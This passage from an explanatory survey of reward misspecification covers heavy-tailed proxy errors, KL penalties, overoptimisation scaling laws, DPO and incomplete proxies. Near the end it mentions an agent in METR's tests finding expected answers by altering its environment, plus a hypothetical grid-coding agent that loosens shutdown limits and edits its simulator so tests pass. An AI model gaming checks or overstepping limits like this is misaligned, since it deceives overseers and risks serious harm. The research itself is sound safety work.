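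El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case in which the true value falls without limit. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, and differs only in having slightly heavier tails for worse outputs. A designer who checked only the mean and variance would notice nothing.

Light tails don't guarantee safety either. In an example from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, G is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when G lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased everywhere. Yet nearly all very high scores come from outputs with G between −1 and 1, so selection can't raise the true value indefinitely. (The paper gives the limiting average as 0. It should be 1, because outputs near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score.)

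This kind of dependence can arise when a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose proxy underestimated how much past recommendations would shift a user's stated preferences. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the true value had a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate had a true value of 56,539, but the one with the highest proxy score had a true value of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe this toy model as suggestive, not as evidence about deployed systems.

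### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy where they expect the reward model to be reasonably accurate. This works well when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. The policy that maximises average proxy reward − β × KL multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy by e^(M/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Since M = G + error, the multiplier equals e^(G/β) × e^(error/β). Because the error is independent of G, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true values, and training improves G exactly as much as if the proxy had no error. In the standard normal case, the average true value is 1/β, which grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

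The split does not protect the true value when the error varies with quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives the extra factor this introduces and gives a two-outcome example in which the reward looks predictive during training, but optimising it lowers the share of outputs that people would accept.

With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty can fail even under independence. Return to the error that exceeds t with probability 1/t². The reference policy produces errors above one million with probability q = 10⁻¹². Now construct a policy that produces them with probability p = 0.0052 and otherwise keeps the relative probabilities of outputs unchanged. Its divergence from the reference policy is

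KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.116 − 0.005 ≈ 0.11 nats

Outputs that score about a million or more now occur 0.52% of the time. Errors above a million average two million, so the mean proxy reward is about 10,400. The average true value doesn't change, because the policy selects outputs by their error, which is unrelated to true value. If the error were normally distributed, the same 0.11 nats could raise the mean proxy reward by at most 0.67, and half of that increase would be true value.

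Going further into the tail makes the trick cheaper. If the policy instead assigns a probability of 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ to errors above a trillion, the mean proxy reward stays the same and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0000002 nats. In general, assigning probability c/t to outcomes above t adds roughly c or more to the mean, at a cost of at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/q(t))

where q(t) is the reference policy's probability of exceeding t. A tail is heavy when it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case ln(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than t, and the cost goes to zero. For an exponential tail, ln(1/q(t)) equals t, so the policy must pay about c nats however far out it goes.

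The core of the result that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart is that, if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. They also prove that the mean of a light-tailed true value can't change much when the KL divergence is small, whether or not the true value is independent of the error. If the true value is standard normal, its mean can change by at most √(2 × KL), which is about 0.47 at 0.11 nats and shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

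The result also applies to language models, because the reward depends only on the finished text and any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some policy for choosing tokens one at a time. Applying the KL penalty to visit counts instead of actions doesn't remove the weakness. The chi-squared penalty from the previous section would be far harder to evade, since the policy with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 27 million.

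Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a related family of penalties based on Rényi divergence, which includes a logarithmic version of chi-squared. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the reward a policy can gain under heavy tails that shrink like e^(−t^θ) with θ below 1. The guarantee does not cover power laws such as 1/t², which have heavier tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves regret bounds for learning with a KL penalty and a flawed model of the reward, but only for light-tailed noise, and leaves heavy tails as an open problem.

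This doesn't mean that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the KL divergence will both keep growing, which may still improve the true value. They are more worried about a fixed KL cap, because once the proxy reward is large, a policy loses little by lowering the quality of its ordinary outputs to make its rare exploits more extreme. Reinforcement learning also has to sample an output before it can reinforce it, so a typical run won't find one with a probability of 10⁻¹² unless milder exploits lead towards it.

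A developer can also exclude heavy tails by bounding the reward. This has drawbacks when the true objective is itself heavy-tailed. For example, if a trading agent's gains and losses count only up to some limit, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one once both exceed that limit.

### Do real reward models have heavy-tailed errors?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. No real reward model is strictly heavy-tailed, because a model with a limited input length can produce only finitely many scores. The practical question is whether its scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

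The researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat had generated. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on generated text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Because random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate highly. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Neither test found the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

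Nobody could observe the true value, so the tests measured rewards instead of errors. Light-tailed rewards make heavy-tailed errors unlikely but don't rule them out. They also don't show that errors are independent of the true value, which the reassuring theorem also requires. Researchers have measured true reward falling as optimisation continues, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the true value.

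Later work has not settled how common heavy-tailed errors are. Zhang and colleagues found that Rényi penalties dampened extreme rewards better than KL did, but they tested their penalties on rewards they had deliberately made heavy-tailed and on token sequences chosen to attack the reward model.

Tail measurements can easily mislead. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for text from four language models. The index is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a power law and negative for a tail with a hard upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, and a standard goodness-of-fit test did not detect a problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that even detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 31,400 prompts.

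The scale of the scores caused another false alarm. The toxicity classifier reports probabilities between 0 and 1, which gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2. Those values would mean very heavy tails. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. These estimates are for toxicity scores rather than reward-model errors, but anyone who measures the tails of a reward model faces the same problems. Zhou also points out that Kwa and colleagues didn't check whether their estimates stayed stable as the cut-off for the tail changed.

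That cut-off matters because tail estimates use only the most extreme samples. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail for each prompt from its highest-scoring responses. Including too many responses biases the estimate with ordinary ones, while including too few leaves little data. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the method measures how responses cluster near the maximum score, not how large an error can become.

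Even a perfect analysis of the sample can miss the part of the tail that matters. Suppose that only one output in ten million has an error from the 1/t² distribution and all other errors are normal. A sample of 30,000 outputs has about a 0.3% chance of including one of these outputs, so the errors will almost certainly look normal. Yet a policy can still place a probability of 0.0052 on errors above a million, and the KL divergence this requires rises only from 0.11 to about 0.2 nats. A stronger search might find these outputs, but there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences.

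### How bounded rewards can still lead to overoptimisation

The true return can also rise and then fall when every reward is bounded and no error is extreme. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. Its explanation uses the direction in which each return rises fastest in the space of visit counts. The visit counts of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each corner belongs to a policy that never randomises.

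If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's direction, a step from the interior in the proxy's direction improves both returns. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope, where some visit count has fallen to zero and can't fall further. Raising the proxy return any more then requires moving along the face, and this new direction may lower the true return.

In a small example, the household robot can clean the attic, clean downstairs or stay on its dock. The true rewards for these actions are 1, 2 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 3, 2 and 0. The robot makes a single decision, so the visit counts are three probabilities and the polytope is a triangle.

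| Stage | Attic | Downstairs | Dock | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Edge of the triangle | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.60 | 1.40 |
| Proxy optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The proxy and true rewards both favour leaving the dock, so the true return rises at first. Once the probability of staying there reaches zero, the robot can only gain more proxy reward by cleaning the attic instead of the rooms downstairs, and the true return falls.

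In larger problems, the training path meets one face after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if training always takes the steepest available direction, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases. Late steps therefore point further from the proxy's own direction, which makes them more likely to reduce the true return. A smaller angle between the proxy and the true reward makes a decline in true return less likely.

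"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" measures how often true return rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised more strongly. The experiments used grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees. In each environment, two random reward functions were blended in different proportions to create proxies at various distances from the true reward. True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Nearly all these proxies are hackable in the strict sense of Skalse and colleagues, yet most runs showed no decline, so whether a decline occurs depends heavily on the path training takes. The 19.3% figure comes from random rewards in small environments, and proxies that people design could do better or worse.

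### Stopping early, and what it costs

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop training. The designer supplies θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin(θ) × ‖R‖

The distance is measured in visit counts, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing any part that is the same for every policy. They prove that the next training step would lower the return under at least one possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy exactly when the inequality holds. If the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases, stopping when the inequality first holds also gives the best worst-case true return of any policy on the path.

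For the robot, ‖R‖ is 2.16 and the angle is about 49°, so the threshold is 1.63. The proxy rises by 2.16 per unit of distance on the way to the edge but by only 0.71 along it, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops the robot at the edge, where its true return is 1.40, the highest on the path.

Another owner might value the attic at 2 and downstairs at 1. This true reward is only 11° from the proxy, but if the owner can't rule out an angle of 49°, the rule stops the robot at the same place. The robot then earns 1.60 instead of the 2 it would have earned by continuing. The rule would let it continue only if the owner could rule out angles above about 19°.

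In the experiments, early stopping prevented every decline in true return, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments. The loss was highest in a grid world where the agent can fall off a cliff. In the randomly generated environments, the average loss was about 10% but the median was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss.

The guarantee depends on θ, just as the correlation-based guarantees in the previous section depend on r. If the true angle is larger than the designer's limit, early stopping may do no better than unrestricted optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive evaluations of the true reward, such as expert judgements. The method also needs visit counts. In large environments, designers can only estimate these by running the policy many times, which can take a lot of computation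 and give noisy results.

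## How true reward rises and falls when a learned reward model is optimised

When developers train a language model against a learned reward model, the training reward can keep rising while the model gets worse. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes this as the recurring pattern in RLHF runs, with scores on downstream evaluations peaking and then declining. Measuring the effect requires estimating true reward at many points in training, and collecting enough human judgements at every point is expensive.

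### A large reward model in place of people

To avoid this cost, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used it to score pairs of answers to the same prompt and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They generated 100,000 such comparisons, kept 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured the gold score, which counted as the true reward, at each stage.

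They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The weights stay fixed, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

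best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficient α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit runs out. Their values differ between methods. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, for example, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats or about 148 samples, with a gain of 1. The gain falls to 0.75 at 22,000 samples and to zero at about 24 million.

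The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so the researchers doubt that it holds for small amounts of optimisation, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse or needed another parameter.

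### What changed the curve

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. With the language model and the number of comparisons fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, so a small fall in β can move the peak a long way. For example, if β falls by a quarter and α/β rises from 3 to 4, the KL divergence at the peak rises from about 55 nats to about 403.

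More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data helped much less than collecting more. A single pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues did not find as clean a trend for data as for proxy size.

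The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so the number of nats that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

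These results don't explain why the gold score falls. As the previous section showed, independent, normally distributed errors alone wouldn't cause a decline. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes answers away from those the proxy was trained on and the proxy's scores become less reliable. That fits the smaller β of larger proxies, but the experiments didn't isolate it from other causes, such as heavy-tailed errors.

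### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response admissible with probability p, so p measures how much the suitable responses to different prompts overlap. A dataset contains M pairwise comparisons, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the rewards nor the prompts to come. A policy with a KL budget of K nats can then improve on the reference policy by at most

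σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof limits the gain in two separate ways. The first limit comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality bounds the average of any quantity under a new policy by the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the quantity's average exponential under the old policy. Apply it to t × (reward − average reward), where t is any positive number. For normal rewards the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so dividing by t gives

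gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one yields only the average reward. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward response among the 2pM compared, and the expected maximum of N normal variables exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 ln N). The option of choosing a response that wasn't compared adds the 1 inside the logarithm.

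With M = 300,000 and p = 1, ln(1 + 2pM) is about 13.3, so increasing the KL budget beyond 13.3 nats doesn't raise the bound above about 5.2σ. Doubling the data to M = 600,000 raises it only to about 5.3σ. Reducing p to 0.01 with M = 300,000 lowers it only to about 4.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get reasonably close to the upper bound if every pair within a small group of responses is compared, instead of spreading the comparisons widely. With 300,000 comparisons, the group can contain 774 responses, and noiseless labels give their complete ranking. When p = 1, always choosing the best of them uses about 6.7 nats and gains about 3.2σ. For large budgets and datasets, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. The lower bound has the same form with noisy labels, but its constant depends on the amount of noise.

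The theorem explains why gains stall, but not why true reward falls. The proxy in the construction scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. A policy's proxy reward therefore equals its true reward on average, and optimising the proxy further never lowers that average. Aouad and colleagues warn that a KL budget growing faster than ln(pM) risks overoptimisation. That risk must come from differences between a trained network's scores and those of this ideal proxy.

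### Testing the 2026 scaling law

The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to provide the gold labels and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy. They also tested an idealised form of reinforcement learning by reweighting the same responses.

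The curve a + b√(ln M) closely fit the peak gold reward, explaining 97% to 99% of the variance (R²) with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. About a third of the noisy labels differed from the noiseless labels.

These figures are better evidence for slow growth than for √(ln M) specifically. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(ln M) had an R² of 99.2% and ln M had 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two are hard to tell apart because the relationship between them is nearly linear from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(ln M) did fit better than ln M by a statistically significant margin.

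The experiments also mostly did not test the link between data and KL budget. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses gives a KL divergence of about 8 nats, well short of 13.3. If p were 1, the upper bound would stop depending on M at about 1,500 comparisons, because the 8-nat limit would then be the smaller term. The measured peaks kept growing well beyond 1,500 comparisons. Either p is far below 1 or the proxies' gains were well below the bound, and nobody measured p.

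More fundamentally, in the theory, comparisons provide no information about a response that nobody compared, yet every response in the test was new to the proxy. The proxies succeeded by generalising from old responses to new ones, which the theory can represent only indirectly through p. The formula therefore summarises these experiments well, but developers can't yet use it to calculate a safe KL budget for a new model.

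### True reward doesn't have to rise and then fall

The shape of the true-reward curve depends on where in its ranking the proxy makes mistakes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-n by ranking the reference policy's outputs by proxy score. The highest-scoring of n samples falls between percentiles a and b, written as fractions, with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. As n grows, the selected output tends to come from nearer the top of the ranking, so the true reward depends more on the quality of the outputs there.

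| True reward as proxy percentile increases | Effect of drawing more samples |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Steady improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls, then rises | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls throughout | Immediate decline |

For example, suppose that outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of learned reward have a true reward of 1 and all others have 0. The average true reward is 0.40 for a single sample, 0.60 for the sample with the highest learned reward out of three, 0.35 for the highest out of ten, and almost 0 for the highest out of a hundred. If the good outputs were at much lower percentiles, true reward would fall from the second sample onwards, because it would peak at a number of samples below one.

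Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall "inevitable" in their abstract, but their theorem allows all four outcomes. They also state in the theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If the top 0.1% of outputs in the example were also good, the average true reward would rise to 0.61 at three samples, fall to 0.05 at 45, and rise again to 0.63 at 1,000. The claim holds when the true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking.

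The proposed remedy is an algorithm that searches for the single best setting, using true rewards for a sample of outputs. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer. In an artificial test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, the softer version earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples. If the true-reward curve turns more than once, the algorithm may settle on the wrong turning point.

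A large error in the reward model needn't cause true reward to decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. However large the constant, the proxy ranks outputs correctly, so drawing more samples never lowers the expected true reward. For best-of-n, the same is true of any proxy that preserves the ranking.

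True performance can also stay flat while the proxy improves. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is one case from a production system, so it doesn't show what further optimisation would have done.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

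Some training methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes the previous section's formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward. This gives an implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here y is a response and β is again the strength of the KL penalty, not the coefficient in the curves above. DPO adjusts the policy directly so that preferred responses have a higher implicit reward than rejected ones.

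Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms don't prevent overoptimisation. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often the new summaries beat those in the dataset, and they used this win rate in place of a gold score.

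For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Under weak penalties, models often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for summary length didn't remove the decline.

The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 also fitted these win rates, but a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. We therefore can't tell from these data which of the two curves direct methods follow.

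The explanation for DPO has to differ from the one for RLHF, since DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the preference data leave too much of the policy undetermined. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. One judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy keeps A and B equally likely, even if it gives almost all its probability to C.

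Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses. Many policies can therefore fit the preferences equally well while favouring responses that nobody judged. When tested in a small artificial environment with a single preference between two sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. This shows that training can cause such a shift, but not that the shift caused the falling win rates in the summarisation experiment.

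In that experiment, the usual training statistics, loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward, had little relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models had both better training statistics and higher win rates. A developer therefore has to evaluate the model's outputs to know when to stop training.

### What a gold model leaves out

Using a gold model keeps the experiment cheap, but it requires assuming that the model's scores match what people want. Gao and colleagues call the difference between the labels and people's actual intentions a separate source of overoptimisation, which their experiment can't measure. In one of their examples, a small proxy selected answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its top choice from ten samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice from 30,000 was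 a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score rose with the extra sampling, though most people would prefer the sponge.

Gold and proxy models may also share mistakes, particularly when they come from the same family, as they did in 2022. If both overrate the same answers, the gold score will keep rising while quality falls. Aouad and colleagues used different families for the gold model and the proxies, which reduces this concern, but they leave human preferences to future work. Human judges also make systematic errors, so replacing the gold model with people wouldn't fully reveal the true reward either.

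All the language-model experiments described here score a single response to a prompt. In a long task, an early action changes the situations the agent faces later, and a harmful action may be impossible to undo. Wahi suggests treating the agent's whole sequence of actions as one output. This works for comparing methods only if the environment and the available actions stay fixed.

In a gold-model experiment, the policy can only submit text to a scorer it can't inspect or alter. An agent working on a live system can change its environment, sometimes including whatever measures its success, and may find the expected answer there, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that their scaling laws may not hold for models that can.

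## When a flawed objective leads to severe harm rather than a small loss

In the experiments on overoptimisation, optimising too far produced worse summaries and answers, and developers could fix this by going back to an earlier version of the model. A flawed objective might also do irreversible damage. Regret is a poor measure of such harm because it compares a policy with the best available one, rather than with what would have happened without the AI system.

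The household robot has a regret of 1 when it cleans the attic instead of the two rooms downstairs. The owner is one clean room better off if nobody else would have cleaned, but one clean room worse off if the robot replaced a cleaner who did both downstairs rooms.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the worst possible return is an equally poor yardstick. It describes what a capable and malicious agent would do, while most researchers worry about agents that cause harm as a by-product of pursuing another goal. Hackability is also a poor yardstick, since a hackable proxy can still produce a good policy.

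### Draining what the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) represent the world as a list of attributes that people value. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the designer's proxy includes only some of them.

For example, suppose a recommendation system affects engagement E and users' well-being W. Screen space and attention are limited, so E + W can't exceed 2. Zero is an arbitrary midpoint on both scales, and either attribute can be negative. The true utility is

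U = 2 − 2^(−E) − 2^(−W)

so each extra unit of an attribute is worth half as much as the one before. The proxy is engagement alone.

| Engagement (proxy) | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −2 | −2.06 |
| 7 | −5 | −30.0 |
| 12 | −10 | −1,022 |

The system can increase engagement only by reducing well-being. This is a good trade at first, because engagement starts low and well-being starts high. After the second row, each unit of engagement gained is worth less than the unit of well-being lost, and the losses soon become enormous.

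The final utility depends on how low well-being can go. If the minimum is 0, utility ends at 0.75, higher than where it started. If the minimum is −10, utility ends at −1,022.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the system could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. Their main theorem says that for any utility level u, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually leaves people at u or below. It needs these conditions:

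- True utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- More of any attribute always uses up more of the shared resources.
- The proxy is continuous, rises with every attribute it includes, and omits at least one.
- The optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.
- For every utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and doesn't extend forever in any direction.
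- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Compactness means roughly that any sufficiently extreme change is either impossible or bad. It holds in the example because of diminishing returns. If the true utility were E + W, the system could trade well-being for engagement forever and utility would stay at 2. The converse of the theorem also holds, so without compactness an optimiser can always push some incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

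The paper's illustration doesn't satisfy all the conditions. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being), whose squares can add up to at most 100. True utility is the sum of the four attributes. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the two omitted attributes settle at zero, because lowering them further would increase their squares and use up resources instead of freeing them. True utility ends at about 14.1, which is a small loss if the system started with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, which add up to 16.

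In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee objected that the paper's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that everything increases in every attribute. This assumption rules out cases where pursuing a proxy also protects something the proxy leaves out. For example, if contented users come back more often, keeping them contented helps a system maximise engagement. Another referee objected that engineers build AI systems for specific tasks and test their objectives before use, whereas the system in the model can change anything.

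### Holding attributes fixed or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to prevent the system from changing any attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy correctly measures the value of the included attributes while the others stay fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. A NeurIPS referee pointed out that this can have perverse effects in a changing world. For example, if a tree's height is an omitted attribute, the system has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

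The second remedy is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. This alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because a system could destroy a large amount of well-being for a tiny gain in engagement before anyone intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces omitted attributes only as far as the proxy gain requires. People then choose a proxy made up of the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility per unit of resources. Small enough steps are then sure to improve true utility. In the recommendation example, engagement is the right proxy until both attributes reach 1, after which people should stop the system.

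Combining the two remedies works better still. In each round, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the rest constant. Under further assumptions about the shape of the utility and the constraint, this converges to the best feasible state. But the designer has to know which attributes are most sensitive, and the same referee objected that working this out requires the true utility function. A designer who had that function could use it as the objective instead. The interactive remedies also require the system not to interfere with people's ability to change its proxy.

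### When a small error is enough

An objective can also cause harm without omitting anything. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study proxies that partly reward a means to an end as if it were an end in itself. In their three-state example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε. Leaving takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a reward of M. From the goal, it returns to the common state.

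With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on reaches the goal about once every 102 steps and earns an average true reward of 0.97 per step. If the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 and is otherwise correct, moving on earns about 1.03 per step in proxy reward, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The best policy under the proxy therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state has the same effect.

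The theorem covers proxies that mix a state's reward with its value, meaning the future reward it leads to. The agent gets stuck once M is large enough and ε is small enough, however small the share of value in the mix, as long as that share doesn't shrink to zero. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever agents can only rarely reach the most rewarding states but can stay in a useful, unrewarding state indefinitely. They leave a general theorem to future work.

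The paper calls the outcome severe because no policy in this environment can do worse. But the agent loses only 1 per step compared with never leaving the common state, so a policy can be the worst possible without being catastrophic.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must communicate to make a proxy reward safe for a very capable agent to optimize. In their model, an outcome is a complete history, such as everything a coding agent will observe while it runs a company's software. The true reward assigns each outcome a number between −1 and 1, regardless of which actions led to it. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

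An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about. The designer doesn't know the environment when writing the proxy, so the theorem uses an outcome's average attainability over all the environments that might be real.

Performance counts as catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold T, which lies between two reference values. The first is the value of the best uninformed policy, meaning one chosen without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. An untrained robot, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. The second is the value of optimising an uninformed reward, where a highly capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect such an agent to rearrange the world in ways that are disastrous for people. The power-seeking theorems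 covered later bear on that expectation.

They illustrate this with a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted. A capable agent rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests could loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then modify the simulator so that the tests still pass. This might cause a catastrophic blackout.

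The main theorem says that any proxy that keeps performance at or above T must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))]

Here p is the expected attainability of the most attainable outcome. The value q is the value of optimising an uninformed reward, plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that this optimisation produces. The expression in brackets, the KL factor, is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability q.

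A simplified version of the proof shows where the two factors come from. It divides all outcomes at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so in most groups the outcome with the highest proxy score has to be good. If a random outcome is good with probability q, making these top-scoring outcomes good with probability T takes at least the KL factor in bits per group. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so the total is at least 1/p times the KL factor.

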